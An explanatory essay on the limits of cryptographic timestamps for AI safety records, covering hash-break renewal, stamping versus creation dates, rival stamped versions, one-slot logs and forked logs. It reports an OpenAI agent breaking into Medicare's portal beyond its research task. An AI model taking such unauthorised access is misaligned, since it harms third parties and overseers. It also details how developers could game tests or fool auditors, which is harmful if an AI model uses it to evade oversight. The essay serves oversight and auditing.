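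Haber and Stornetta note that a forger needs two documents that both make sense, and they estimate that only about one in 128^N strings of N bytes is acceptable English text. This makes a short plain-text memo harder to forge. It helps much less with a PDF, where a forger can hide meaningless bytes, or with a salted record, because a salt is supposed to look random.

The remedy is to renew stamps before the break. Suppose R's token uses SHA-256, and cryptographers begin to doubt SHA-256 in 2035. The developer joins R and its token, hashes them with a newer function and gets a new stamp on the result. A reader in 2040 checks the new stamp first and learns that R and the token existed in 2035. In 2035 nobody could yet forge the token or find a second file that matched it, so the reader can also accept the original date of 3 March.

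The new stamp has to cover R as well as the token, because the token contains only R's old hash. This requirement is a correction by Bayer and colleagues. If the developer renews after the break, the new stamp shows only that R existed by its own date.

A Bitcoin proof is a long series of hashes, so it needs renewing for the same reason. The new stamp has to cover R, the proof and the block header.

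### The December 2026 statement

The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 raise the immediate question of whether holders of signed tokens should renew them. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Their statement does not mention timestamps or hash functions. Three days earlier, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government offices had said that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat.

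Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes guidance in which the NSA asks organisations to look for several older or non-recommended schemes. These include most elliptic curves, which are mathematical structures behind many signature schemes, but not the large curves P-384 and P-521. He cautions that a scheme missing from the NSA's recommended list isn't necessarily insecure.

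The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda goes further in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), inferring that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that P-384 and RSA, another common signature scheme, might do as stopgaps. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken, although cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people. None of these public statements from the companies or the government confirms either claim.

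If Valsorda is right, tokens from a TSA that signs with P-256 are at risk. Someone able to exploit the weakness fully could work out the TSA's private key from its public key. This would have the same effect as stealing the key, except that the TSA would not notice and the issuer would have no reason to revoke the TSA's certificate. A reader can check the token and the certificate to see which signature scheme the TSA uses. The reader should also check how the issuer signed the certificate, because a forged certificate would do just as much damage.

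The announcement is a good reason to renew existing tokens soon, since renewal works only if it comes before forgery is possible. Outsiders can't tell how much time is left. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. The announcement is not a reason to discard existing tokens, since it reports no forged timestamps and does not claim that anyone can forge a signature in practice.

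These two companies know about weaknesses they have not published, which is a further problem for signed tokens on their own safety records. There is no evidence that either has forged a token or could, but a reader can't rule out forgery by looking at the token. An anchored stamp avoids the problem because its date doesn't depend on a TSA's signature.

The guidance that Garrett quotes is about key exchange, signatures and certificates, but the proof that connects a file to a Bitcoin block uses only hashes. The companies' assurance about NIST's post-quantum standards is mildly encouraging. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures out of hash functions such as SHA-256, so a severe break of SHA-256 would be hard to reconcile with that assurance. But SLH-DSA's designers avoided relying on collision resistance, which timestamps need, so the assurance doesn't show that the timestamps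 are secure.

Bitcoin payments rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Breaking the curve could let thieves take coins, and a collapse in Bitcoin's value could leave miners with less reason to protect the chain. Breaking it would not change the block headers that people have already copied.

To make its existing tokens last, a developer can bundle each record with its token, the TSA's certificate and evidence that the issuer had not revoked the certificate. It can then put all the bundles in one Merkle tree, anchor the root in Bitcoin and get a new token for the same root from a TSA that uses a post-quantum signature scheme. One anchor and one new token can cover thousands of records, but the developer has to keep the bundles and their inclusion proofs.

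## Why a stamp does not show when a record was created

Even a stamp that nobody can forge dates only the stamping. At least four times matter for report R, and the stamp fixes just one of them:

- The event is the test on which the model scored 14%. Suppose it took place on 20 February.
- The writing ended when somebody finished R, say on 24 February.
- The stamping happened at 10:00 on 3 March.
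- The disclosure came on 10 March, when the developer published R alongside the model.

Outsiders can date the disclosure because they saw it. The stamp gives them the latest date staff could have finished writing R, but not the earliest. The token would look the same whether staff finished R one minute or one year before requesting it. Any test behind the 14% figure happened earlier still, and if someone made up the figure, there was no test.

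In a mailing-list post, Todd (2016), who created OpenTimestamps, sketched what software might display for a program change stamped by four services. In his example, Google's time service attested that the change existed by 01:28, Litecoin by 04:45, Bitcoin by 05:25 and Ethereum by 06:12, all on the same morning. These times don't conflict, because each is only the latest time the change could have been created, and the earliest is the most informative. Todd pointed out that none of them shows when the author created the change.

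Haber and Stornetta had made the same point about their own schemes in 1991. The schemes were designed to set both an earliest and a latest time for the stamping. But they wrote that if any time can pass between finishing a document and stamping it, any method can only set a latest date for the document. They concluded that a stamp is in general only "evidence that a document has not been back-dated".

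For some claims, it is enough to know that a record existed by the time it was stamped. If R is older than its stamp, it still came before the release on 10 March, and if T is older than its stamp, the developer committed to its threshold even earlier than it can prove. But a stamp doesn't show the earliest date a record could have been created, which matters when the developer benefits from something having happened late, such as seeing a test result or discovering an incident.

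### When stamping is part of making the record

Haber and Stornetta allow one exception. If stamping is part of the act that creates the record, the limits on the stamp's date also apply to the record. Their example is a telephone switch that passes on linking data when each call ends and will not process the next call without it. Each call is then fixed between its neighbours, which sets an earliest and a latest limit on its time. They suggest doing the same for stock trades and currency exchanges.

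An AI evaluation could work similarly. A server would release question 2 only after receiving a hash of the model's answer to question 1, and would add each hash to a published chain. Every answer would then have a stamp a few seconds before it and another a few seconds after.

But a developer that already has the questions can run the whole test in February, save the answers and send them to the server in March. The chain would then show only when the answers reached the server and were stamped, not when the developer ran the test. The exception applies only if someone outside the company runs the server and keeps the questions secret until the test starts.

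### The order of stamps and the order of knowledge

The TSA stamped threshold memo T on 1 March and report R on 3 March. It is tempting to conclude that the developer set its threshold before it knew the score, but the same two stamps fit this sequence:

1. On 20 February the model scores 14%.
2. On 27 February staff who have seen the score write T and set the threshold at 20%.
3. On 1 March the developer has T stamped.
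4. On 3 March it has R stamped.

Both stamps are genuine and both dates are right. If the model had scored 24%, the staff could have written 30% into T instead. The developer only has to hold R back for a few days, which takes no effort and leaves no trace in either token. Preregistered scientific studies have the same weakness when a researcher registers a prediction after looking at the data.

To rule this out, an outsider needs to know the earliest date the test could have been run. Ordinary facts sometimes establish that date. For example, if T was stamped the previous year and the developer clearly did not start training the model until January, nobody could have known the model's score when writing T. Developers who want credit for fixing a threshold in advance should therefore stamp it long before they have a model to test. A stamp from two days before the report is weak evidence that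 the threshold came before the test, even though the order of the two stamps is certain.

R may also describe the wrong model. *Timestamps: main issues on their use and implementation* notes that a stamp on the result of a computation guarantees nothing about the data used in that computation. Suppose the developer tested a version from January, which scored 14%, and then trained the model for six more weeks. The version released on 10 March might have scored 26%. Readers would then wrongly take 14% as the released version's score, even though the report and its stamp were both true.

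California's Senate Bill 53 requires new risk summaries when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, but it gives large developers some discretion over which changes are substantial enough. Each one describes in its own framework how it decides.

R can identify the model by including a hash of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A regulator with access to the released model could then hash its weights and compare the two hashes, but most outsiders have no such access to a closed model. A match would show only that R identifies the right model. To find out whether the developer tested that model, the regulator would have to rerun some of the test.

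### OpenAI's Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The Australian government later presented parliament with almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. The prime minister disclosed the breach at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

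| Time | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | The agent retrieved non-public data from the portal |
| Internal record | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the breach |
| Report | 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
| Public disclosure | 23 September | The prime minister announced the breach |

The first three dates are in Australian time. By those dates, 54 days passed between the breach and the latest date for OpenAI's internal record, and another 29 days passed before the email.

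If OpenAI had timestamped its email on 10 September, the stamp would have shown that the company knew about the breach by then, but not when it found out. A discovery on 20 June would have fitted the stamp as well as one on 9 September. The internal record moves the date back to August, but it too gives only a latest possible date, because the timeline gives the date as "by" 12 August. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) also reports that OpenAI learnt of the breach in August.

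OpenAI has not disputed that it waited. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. When only the developer knows about an incident, it holds nearly all the evidence of when it found out.

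Stamping more records would not have shown when OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of past agent runs, so it must have had some record of the June run before anyone recognised what that record contained. If OpenAI had stamped its logs every night, the stamps would have shown that it had the evidence in June, but not whether anyone had read it.

Those stamps would still have helped establish what the agent did. Haber and Stornetta recommend that companies routinely stamp their business documents, because by the time anyone realises which ones are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. A company needs only one stamp a day if it puts each document's hash in a daily log and stamps the log.

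It can also be hard to say when an organisation learned something. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A developer can also learn of a problem in stages, from an automated alert to an analyst's suspicion to a manager's confirmation, and it can pick a late stage as the moment of discovery.

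### Deadlines that run from discovery

Developers have 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law does not define "discovering." If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

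The EU's code of practice sets similar deadlines of five days for cybersecurity incidents and fifteen for serious harm. In *Whoops, we did it again*, an article for insurers, Sellers (2026) objects that such deadlines work only once everyone agrees when the period began, and that the provider decides this for itself. Sellers's example is an earlier episode in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI filed an incident report about it with the European Commission, but the Commission would not confirm when the report arrived. Outsiders could not date the start of the period or the arrival of the report.

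The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's AI safety law. The law's definition covers certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not covered an earlier OpenAI hack either.

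A stamp on the email of 10 September would not show whether the email met a 15-day deadline, because that depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If the deadline had run from 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August, and the email would have been 14 days late. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 26 August, the same email would have been on time.

California law requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, but it does not require the date of discovery. These requirements are a minimum, so the office could also ask for the discovery date and the developer's earliest internal record of the incident, with its stamp. If a developer said it discovered an incident on 30 August but its own ticket had a stamp from 12 August, the office would know the stated date was wrong.

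That check can show that a report was late, but not that it was prompt, since staff may have known about an incident for weeks before writing anything down. It also gives a developer that fears missing the deadline a reason not to stamp its early notes. Outsiders could not run the check, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

Legislators could instead count the deadline from the date of the incident, which outsiders can often establish more easily than the date of discovery. The victim's server logs, for example, might show when an intrusion happened. But a developer acting in good faith could then miss the deadline before it discovered the incident. As a compromise, legislators could keep the deadline that runs from discovery and require developers to explain any long gap between the incident and its discovery.

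### Finding an earliest date with public randomness

To get a lower bound, the author of a file has to include the kind of unpredictable information that Bayer and colleagues called for. A long random number that someone else publishes on a schedule is ideal. There are several sources:

- NIST's randomness beacon publishes a new 512-bit value every minute.
- drand, a network of independent organisations, jointly computes a new value every few seconds.
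- The hash of a recent Bitcoin block is unknown until a miner finds the block.

Readers have to trust that the developer did not get the value early. NIST's staff could in principle leak a value before its release. A large enough group of drand's members would have to collude to do the same. But drand's values are elliptic-curve digital signatures, so anyone who could break the curve could compute future values. After the December announcement, a cautious developer would therefore combine values from two unrelated sources.

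The Bitcoin network accepts block timestamps up to two hours ahead of the actual time. A late timestamp is harmless for an anchored stamp, which shows only that a file existed by that time. But when a file contains a block's hash to show that it was created after the block, a late timestamp makes the file look newer than it is. A file that contains the hash of a block timestamped 13:00 may date from as early as 11:00.

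Suppose the developer pastes NIST's random value for 12:00 on 2 March into R and has R stamped at 10:00 on 3 March. Somebody must have completed that exact file within those 22 hours. But staff could have run the test and written the rest of the report in February, then added the value just before requesting the stamp.

### Using the random value to choose the test

The random value tells readers more if the test itself depends on it. Suppose the developer has a bank of 10,000 numbered questions, and each official test uses 200 of them. The procedure could go as follows:

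1. T contains a hash of the question bank, the rule for choosing questions, and a promise to use NIST's value for 12:00 on 2 March. The TSA stamps T on 1 March.
2. When NIST publishes the value, the developer hashes it together with each question number and picks the 200 questions with the lowest hashes.
3. The developer puts those questions to the model, writes R and has it stamped on 3 March.
4. A reader repeats step 2 and checks that R reports on the right question numbers. An auditor with access to the secret bank checks the questions and answers.

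The developer can put all 10,000 questions to the model in February, save the answers, and look up the 200 it needs when the random value appears. It doesn't have to prepare a separate report for each of the roughly 10^424 possible sets of 200 questions. If each question costs 10 cents to run, this preparation costs $1,000, compared with $20 for an honest test. The random value therefore sets no lower bound on when the model answered the questions.

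A developer with all the answers could also pick a favourable value if T did not name one in advance. Suppose the model scores 30% on the full bank, well above the 20% threshold. It would score 20% or less on a random set of 200 questions only about once in 1,000 draws. But NIST publishes 1,440 values a day, so the developer could expect to find about one passing test a day and claim it had always meant to use that minute's value. Because T names the value and was stamped the day before, the developer gets only one draw.

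Preparing the answers in advance becomes impractical if the random value generates the questions instead of selecting them. For instance, the bank could hold 200 templates, each with six blanks and 20 options per blank. Each template has 20^6, or 64 million, versions, which makes 12.8 billion questions in total. Running them all at 10 cents each would cost $1.28 billion. If the answers depend on how the blanks are filled, the developer must have run nearly all of the test after noon on 2 March, and therefore after the TSA stamped T.

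An easier solution is for an outside evaluator to keep the question bank and hand over the 200 questions only after the random value appears. Readers then have to trust that the evaluator did not share the bank earlier.

Neither version shows which model answered, since an older model can answer new questions too. The developer can also run the test several times between noon on 2 March and the stamp on R, and keep the best result. Stamping R sooner leaves less time for this, but a developer with plenty of computers can do many runs at once.

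New questions also do not stop the developer from guessing the score. Suppose the model scored 14% on a private test of 200 similar questions that staff ran in February. If the questions in both tests are equally hard and independent of one another, the model's chance of scoring above 20% on the official test is only about 1 in 20. The staff could safely write a 20% threshold into T on 1 March and wait for the random value. Readers would have good evidence that the official test came after the threshold, but not that the developer set the threshold without knowing roughly how the model would do. They would also need to know that there was no earlier test, which they can't learn from the date of the official one.

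## Why a stamp does not rule out rival versions

Suppose the developer has not run the biology test by 3 March. It writes two reports anyway, one giving a score of 14% and the other 27%, and has a TSA stamp both. If no outsider then tests the model, the developer shows the 14% report and releases the model without extra safeguards. If a government evaluator tests the model on 8 March and gets 27%, the developer shows the 27% report, adds the safeguards and says it found the danger first.

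Both tokens are genuine and both dates are right, and nothing in either one reveals the other.

A developer can also use rival versions to get around two precautions against choosing a threshold to fit the score. The first is to stamp the threshold memo long before there is a model to test. The developer can stamp 100 memos that early, with thresholds from 1% to 100%, and later show the one whose threshold is just above the score. The second is to name in T the random value that determines the test questions, which is meant to limit the developer to one draw. If the developer stamps 1,440 versions of T, one for each minute of 2 March, it gets 1,440 draws. A model that would pass on only one draw in 1,000 then has about a three-in-four chance of passing at least once.

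### Predicting every outcome

A timestamped copy of a chat may not settle an argument about what someone said. In Todd's example, a colleague said X in an online chat last year and now claims to have said Y. Anyone who knew at the time that X and Y would matter could have stamped two versions of the log, one with each statement.

An old swindle works the same way. *Predictions About the Prediction Scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) describes a swindler who writes to 32 people about a coming match, telling half of them that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. The swindler then drops the 16 who got the wrong prediction and repeats the process with the rest. After three matches, four people have seen only correct predictions, and the swindler offers to sell them the next one. It is quicker to send each person a single email that predicts several matches. Five matches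 have 32 possible combinations of results, so if each person gets a different combination, one of them will see five correct predictions.

The swindler has to send wrong predictions to 31 people, who might compare what they received. But the developer sends out only hashes, so nobody else can read the versions it doesn't use.

For *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) made 12 PDF files that had the same hash but each named a different person as the next president, including Barack Obama and Paris Hilton. They published the hash and announced that it belonged to a document naming the winner. Nothing in any one file showed that the others existed. They explained the trick on the same page, because they wanted people to stop using MD5, the broken hash function that made it possible. Making the files took 11 collisions, and they could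 find each one in under two days with a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC.

Cryptographers don't necessarily count this as a failure of time-stamping, since a stamp isn't meant to show that only one file existed. Buldas and Laur (2006), in *Do Broken Hash Functions Affect the Security of Time-Stamping Schemes?*, consider an inventor who makes two files with the same hash, stamps one and later claims credit for the other. They write that this is "not an attack in terms of time-stamping", because both files existed at about the same time.

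### 1,024 versions under one stamp

A developer can use a Merkle tree to put any number of files under one root. It therefore doesn't need to give 12 files the same hash, which a sound hash function would prevent.

A record with ten yes-or-no findings, such as whether a model could complete each of ten dangerous tasks, has 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions. The developer's software can write them all, build a tree and get one stamp for the root. Building the tree takes 2,047 hashes, which a laptop can compute in a fraction of a second. The proof for any one version contains ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. Todd uses a tree of 10,000 files to show how OpenTimestamps keeps costs down for honest users, but a dishonest developer who stamps rival versions gets the same savings.

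Each extra yes-or-no finding doubles the number of possible versions. At a million versions a second, covering every version takes about one second for 20 findings, 13 days for 40 and 36 years for 50. A long record is therefore hard to cover completely only if it is stamped as a single file. If the developer stamps each finding separately, one "yes" file and one "no" file per finding are enough, so 100 files cover every possible outcome for 50 findings. Readers should prefer one stamp on a whole record to separate stamps on its parts.

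The developer may not need every version. If each of the ten findings independently has a 90% chance of being "no", a record with "no" for all ten has a 35% chance of being right. The 56 versions with at most two "yes" findings have a 93% chance of including the right one.

If a developer doesn't salt its versions, a reader can catch it by hashing the other 1,023 versions and looking for the neighbour's hash that the proof discloses. Giving every version its own salt makes this search infeasible.

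Neither the salt nor the tree looks suspicious. Salting confidential records is good practice, and a developer that stamps a thousand ordinary records a day would also have proofs of about ten hashes. OpenTimestamps combines files from many users, so a proof's length doesn't show how many files came from the developer.

### How much a matching stamp is worth

A likelihood ratio can show how strong a stamp is as evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if another is true. A European guideline for forensic experts, which NIST quotes, describes the ratio as a measure of how strongly findings support one proposition over the other. The evidence favours the first explanation if the ratio is above 1, and neither if it is exactly 1.

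Suppose an outside audit in April establishes the correct answers to the ten yes-or-no questions. The developer then produces a record with the same ten answers and a stamp from 3 March. One explanation is that the developer already knew the answers on 3 March, and the other is that it was guessing:

likelihood ratio = P(matching record, if it knew) / P(matching record, if it was guessing)

A developer that knew the answers would have a matching record, so the top of the fraction is 1. If all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, the bottom depends on how many versions a guessing developer stamped:

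| Versions stamped | Chance that one matches | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 1 in 32 | 32 |
| 1,024 | Certain | 1 |

A match between a stamped record and an audit's findings is strong evidence if the developer could have stamped only one version. But a developer that stamped every rival version would have a matching record whatever the audit found, so the match would not be evidence.

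Readers don't know how many versions there were, so they have to allow for rivals. Let q be the probability that a guessing developer would have stamped every version, and assume that otherwise it would have stamped one. The ratio's denominator is then q + (1 − q)/1,024. The ratio falls from 1,024 to about 10 if q is 10%, and to about 91 if q is 1%. It cannot exceed 1/q, so adding findings to the record soon stops helping, unless there are so many that the developer couldn't have stamped every version.

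*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a similar problem, in which a "clever arguer" is hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer cannot lie to the buyer but can leave things out. Similarly, a developer with rival versions shows only genuine stamps, but their value as evidence depends on what else the developer could have shown.

### Records that nobody knew would matter

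A developer can prepare rival versions only for a question it anticipates. Haber and Stornetta call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody had the knowledge or motive to tamper with it until long after its creation. One of Todd's examples is a two-year-old copy of a defendant's website in a public archive. To plant a false copy with a valid old stamp, someone would have had to break into the archive well before they knew there would be a lawsuit. The chat log is also good evidence if nobody knew last year that X and Y would matter.

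Buldas and Saarepera formalize this idea in *On Provably Secure Time-Stamping Schemes*. In their model, a thief publishes hashes, waits for an inventor to disclose an invention, and then tries to connect a slightly altered description to one of the earlier hashes. They show that time-stamping can't be secure for documents that are too predictable, because the thief can guess the document and stamp the guess.

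One measure of predictability is the chance that two documents, drawn independently from the same range of possibilities, are identical. For ten findings that are equally likely to be yes or no, the chance is 1 in 1,024. If each finding is 90% likely to be "no", it is about 1 in 7. Salting the record doesn't help, because the developer chooses the salt and the contents have to be unpredictable to the developer.

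AI safety records vary widely in this respect:

| Record | Could the developer foresee which version would help? |
|---|---|
| Nightly log of routine agent runs | Usually not, unless someone noticed a problem before the stamp |
| Score on a test with a published threshold | Yes, a score below the threshold avoids extra safeguards |
| Threshold memo | Yes, any threshold above the eventual score will do |
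| Memo on whether to release a model | Yes, one memo in favour and one against cover both outcomes |
| Incident report | Yes, once staff know about the incident, because a later discovery date makes the report look prompt |

Routine logs often qualify as tamper-unpredictable. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing past runs, so if it had stamped its logs every night in June, it would have had no reason to prepare a harmless version of that run before stamping. But if an alert had gone off on the afternoon of the run, staff could have written a second version before that night's stamp.

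A stamp does not rule out rival versions of test results measured against a published threshold. The developer has known the 20% threshold since it published its framework, so it has had plenty of time to prepare. Todd uses ByteCoin, a cryptocurrency that appeared to have a two-year-old community, to show how long such preparation could last. He points out that creating a cryptocurrency could well take two years, which is long enough to collect valid stamps on things the public never saw.

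### Long transcripts

A long record can be harder to fake than a short one. Changing a reported figure from 14% to 27% takes a second, but a fake 300-page transcript of a model's answers has to be consistent throughout. Length offers less protection than it used to, because language models can write long, plausible text with little effort. Details still help only if the developer couldn't have known them in advance and an outsider can check them, such as questions that an independent evaluator released only during the test.

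Outsiders can currently check little of this. Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check* that they can't confirm that a developer tested the system they are using, or that a transcript is complete.

Cryptography could make some rival transcripts harder to fabricate. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. With such proofs, the developer couldn't replace a dangerous answer with a harmless one written by its staff. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

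FlashProve would not stop a developer from choosing among genuine answers. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests only 30% of the time. The developer can repeat each of ten dangerous requests until the model refuses, which takes about 33 attempts in total on average. The developer then has ten real refusals with valid proofs and can stamp a transcript that contains only those.

### Honest drafts

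A second stamped version is not in itself a sign of fraud. Staff correct mistakes, and a developer that stamps its files every night will stamp several drafts of the same report. Each honest draft replaces the one before it, whereas a developer with rival versions keeps them all available until it learns from some outside event which one it needs.

Anthropic handles drafts in its ledger of security flaws by never removing a hash, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). If staff edit the details of a finding, the edited version gets a new hash and entry, and the ledger marks the old entry as withdrawn. If an outside security firm revises its severity rating for a finding, the finding's published page shows the new rating beside the one the hash covers.

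Outsiders can therefore see that an earlier version existed, but they can't always see what it contained. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the ledger shows only the hash and the commitment date. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, so some withdrawals are unsurprising. Nothing suggests that the company has used them to hide rival versions, but an outsider can't tell whether a withdrawn entry had a typo or a different severity rating.

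A developer could remove most of that doubt by publishing the old version alongside the final one and explaining the change. It could also include the hash of each draft in the next, so that readers can trace the final report back through every earlier draft. But a dishonest developer could prepare two complete series of drafts, one ending in 14% and the other in 27%, and show only one of them.

### One slot in one log

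Readers can close this gap with a rule about which record counts. The rule is that a safety record counts only if it fills one named slot in one named log. For the biology test, it could work as follows:

1. Before the test, the developer's framework names the log and the slot, for instance "Model M, hazardous biology, official score", and sets a deadline for filling it.
2. The developer enters R's hash in the slot.
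3. The log accepts only one original entry per slot. The developer can add a correction, but the original stays where readers can see it.
4. When the developer publishes R, a reader hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the slot.

The developer can still have a TSA stamp the 27% report, but it gains nothing, because nobody will accept that report if the 14% report is in the slot.

The slot has to hold the hash of the record itself. If the log allowed the root of a Merkle tree, the developer could enter one root for all 1,024 versions and choose among them later. The developer also must not be able to create its own slots, or it could fill one for "run A" and another for "run B" and decide afterwards which run was official. The deadline has to come before any outside result that the developer could use to choose which version to enter.

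Even then, the rule only stops the developer from choosing after it has filled the slot. The developer could still run the test five times beforehand and enter the lowest score, or enter a made-up one.

Land registration uses a similar rule. Todd explains that buyers once relied on a chain of title deeds going back to the first owner. They had to establish that each deed was valid and that no other valid deed existed. The Torrens system, which began in Australia, replaced these chains with a central register. Roughly, a transfer is valid only if it is in the register. If an owner sells the same land twice, anyone can see both transfers, and the first one counts.

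### Proving that something was not published

Todd distinguishes timestamping from what he calls proof of publication, and complains that people often say "timestamping" when they need the stronger tool. Proof of publication covers three related proofs:

- **Proof of receipt** shows that every member of an audience has received a message.
- **Proof of non-publication** shows that nobody has published a particular message.
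- **Proof of membership** shows a reader that they belong to the audience, so they know they have looked everywhere the message could have appeared.

His example is a legal notice that has to appear in a major newspaper. A court can search the paper's archive to establish that the notice did not appear. The search is conclusive because the court knows today's date and trusts the paper never to print two different editions with the same date, so it knows it has checked every issue.

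A reader of R needs the same kind of search to show that the slot has no other entry. Searching Bitcoin for a rival stamp wouldn't work, because an OpenTimestamps payment contains only a combined hash, and nobody can tell from it which files it covers. Todd raises a related objection to services such as Factom, which put a single hash in Bitcoin for many customers' messages. If the service published a hash without revealing which messages it covers, customers could no longer prove that they had not published a particular message, because the hash might cover it.

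The developer can prove that it published an entry without disclosing R. Todd notes that the published data can be encrypted or look like random characters, and that the audience can be small. The log can show the slot's name and R's hash while the report stays confidential.

Todd also suggests a Merkle tree arranged by name, which he describes for website certificates. In one version of this design, a reader hashes the slot's name and follows the bits of the result through the tree, going left for each 0 and right for each 1. This leads to a single place, which contains one entry or is empty. A short proof shows which, so the reader can confirm that a slot is empty without reading the whole log.

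In his 2017 talk *Building On Bitcoin*, Todd listed uniqueness as a separate proof, which shows that a name has the same single value everywhere. He proposed providing this proof with "single-use seals", which build on Bitcoin's rule against spending the same coin twice.

In *Why OpenTimestamps does not "linearize" its transactions*, Todd (2022) responded to a critic who complained that OpenTimestamps lets people rewrite history. He wrote that timestamps have significant limitations but are almost free and easy to add to existing systems, while schemes that prove uniqueness need much more engineering and redesign. To use such a scheme for AI safety records, developers and regulators would also have to agree on the log, the slots and the deadlines.

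The one-slot rule works only if everyone sees the same log. If the log's operator shows a journalist a copy with the 14% report in the slot and a regulator a copy with the 27% report, each will find exactly one entry.

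## How one log can show two histories

A reader can check that a log's operator has not tampered with earlier entries, but only by comparing the log with what that reader saw before.

### Checking that a log has only grown

A log is append-only if its operator adds entries at the end and never changes, removes or reorders the earlier ones. Nobody can stop an operator from editing its own database, so readers look for signs of editing using the log's checkpoints, which are signed statements of its size and current root.

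Suppose an auditor has a checkpoint for four entries, arranged in a Merkle tree like the four files in the earlier example. The entries' hashes are a, b, c and d, the hashes of the two pairs are g and h, and the root is k. The developer then adds two entries with hashes e and f. Hashing e and f together gives m, and hashing k and m together gives the new root, n. The developer signs a second checkpoint for six entries with root n.

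To show that it left the first four entries alone, the developer sends a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that connects the old root to the new one. Here the list contains only m, and the auditor checks it in three steps:

1. Check the developer's signature on both checkpoints.
2. Join k, from the old checkpoint, and m, in that order, and hash them.
3. Compare the result with n, from the new checkpoint.

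If the developer had altered entry 2, then b, g and k would all have changed. The new root would be computed from a different k, and the developer would need a hash collision to make the auditor's old k produce the same root. The auditor can confirm this without reading any of the six entries.

Most consistency proofs contain more than one hash, because the old root usually isn't a node in the new tree. With three entries, for example, the root is the hash of g and c. When a fourth entry is added, the log hashes c with the new entry's hash, d, and the old root is no longer part of the tree. The proof then consists of c, d and g, which the auditor can use to compute both roots. Like inclusion proofs, consistency proofs stay short even for large logs.

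### Two branches after entry 4

Suppose the first four entries are routine records, and the developer writes two versions of what comes next. On one branch, entry 5 is R, with its score of 14%, and entry 6 is a decision to release the model without extra safeguards. On the other, entry 5 is a report with a score of 27%, and entry 6 is a plan to add the safeguards.

The developer signs a six-entry checkpoint for each branch. It shows the 14% branch to an outside auditor, whose approval it wants before the release. It shows the 27% branch to its board, so that nobody can later accuse the managers of hiding the danger from the directors. In the board's branch, the hash of the last two entries is m′ and the root is n′.

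| Check | Auditor's result | Board's result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the developer's signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the log extend the four-entry checkpoint? | Yes, k and m give n | Yes, k and m′ give n′ |
| Is the report in the log? | Yes, with a score of 14% | Yes, with a score of 27% |
| Does the slot for the official score have exactly one entry? | Yes | Yes |

The auditor cannot find a fault by examining its own copy, because each branch is a valid log by itself. The fraud is in keeping two branches of the same log. Just's dishonest time-stamping service committed the same kind of fraud when it attached two certificates to the same predecessor.

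### Stamping every checkpoint

Timestamps don't reveal the fork, just as they don't reveal rival reports. The developer can have a TSA stamp both six-entry checkpoints at 10:00 on 3 March, and can anchor both in Bitcoin. If the auditor and the board require hourly stamps, the developer can have both versions of the log stamped every hour.

Frequent stamping limits forks that the developer starts after the fact. Suppose the developer keeps a single log with the 14% report until 8 March, when a government evaluator gets 27%. The developer wishes it had logged 27% on 3 March. It can go back to entry 4 and start a new branch, but it can't get stamps for that branch from before 8 March. A board that expects a stamped checkpoint every hour would see a five-day gap in the new branch.

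If the log is stamped hourly, the developer has about an hour after making an entry to decide it wants a second version. It therefore has to prepare forks before it knows which branch it will need. As with rival versions, preparing them is easier for a test score than for a routine log.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of AI agents' actions, includes a test with forks at ten places in a 10,000-event log. Software that checked one branch at a time could not detect the forks, but it detected all ten when it also compared each branch's root with a root anchored outside the log. This works if all readers know to look in the same place and find only one root there. A developer that anchors both roots and tells each reader about only one would still pass the comparison.

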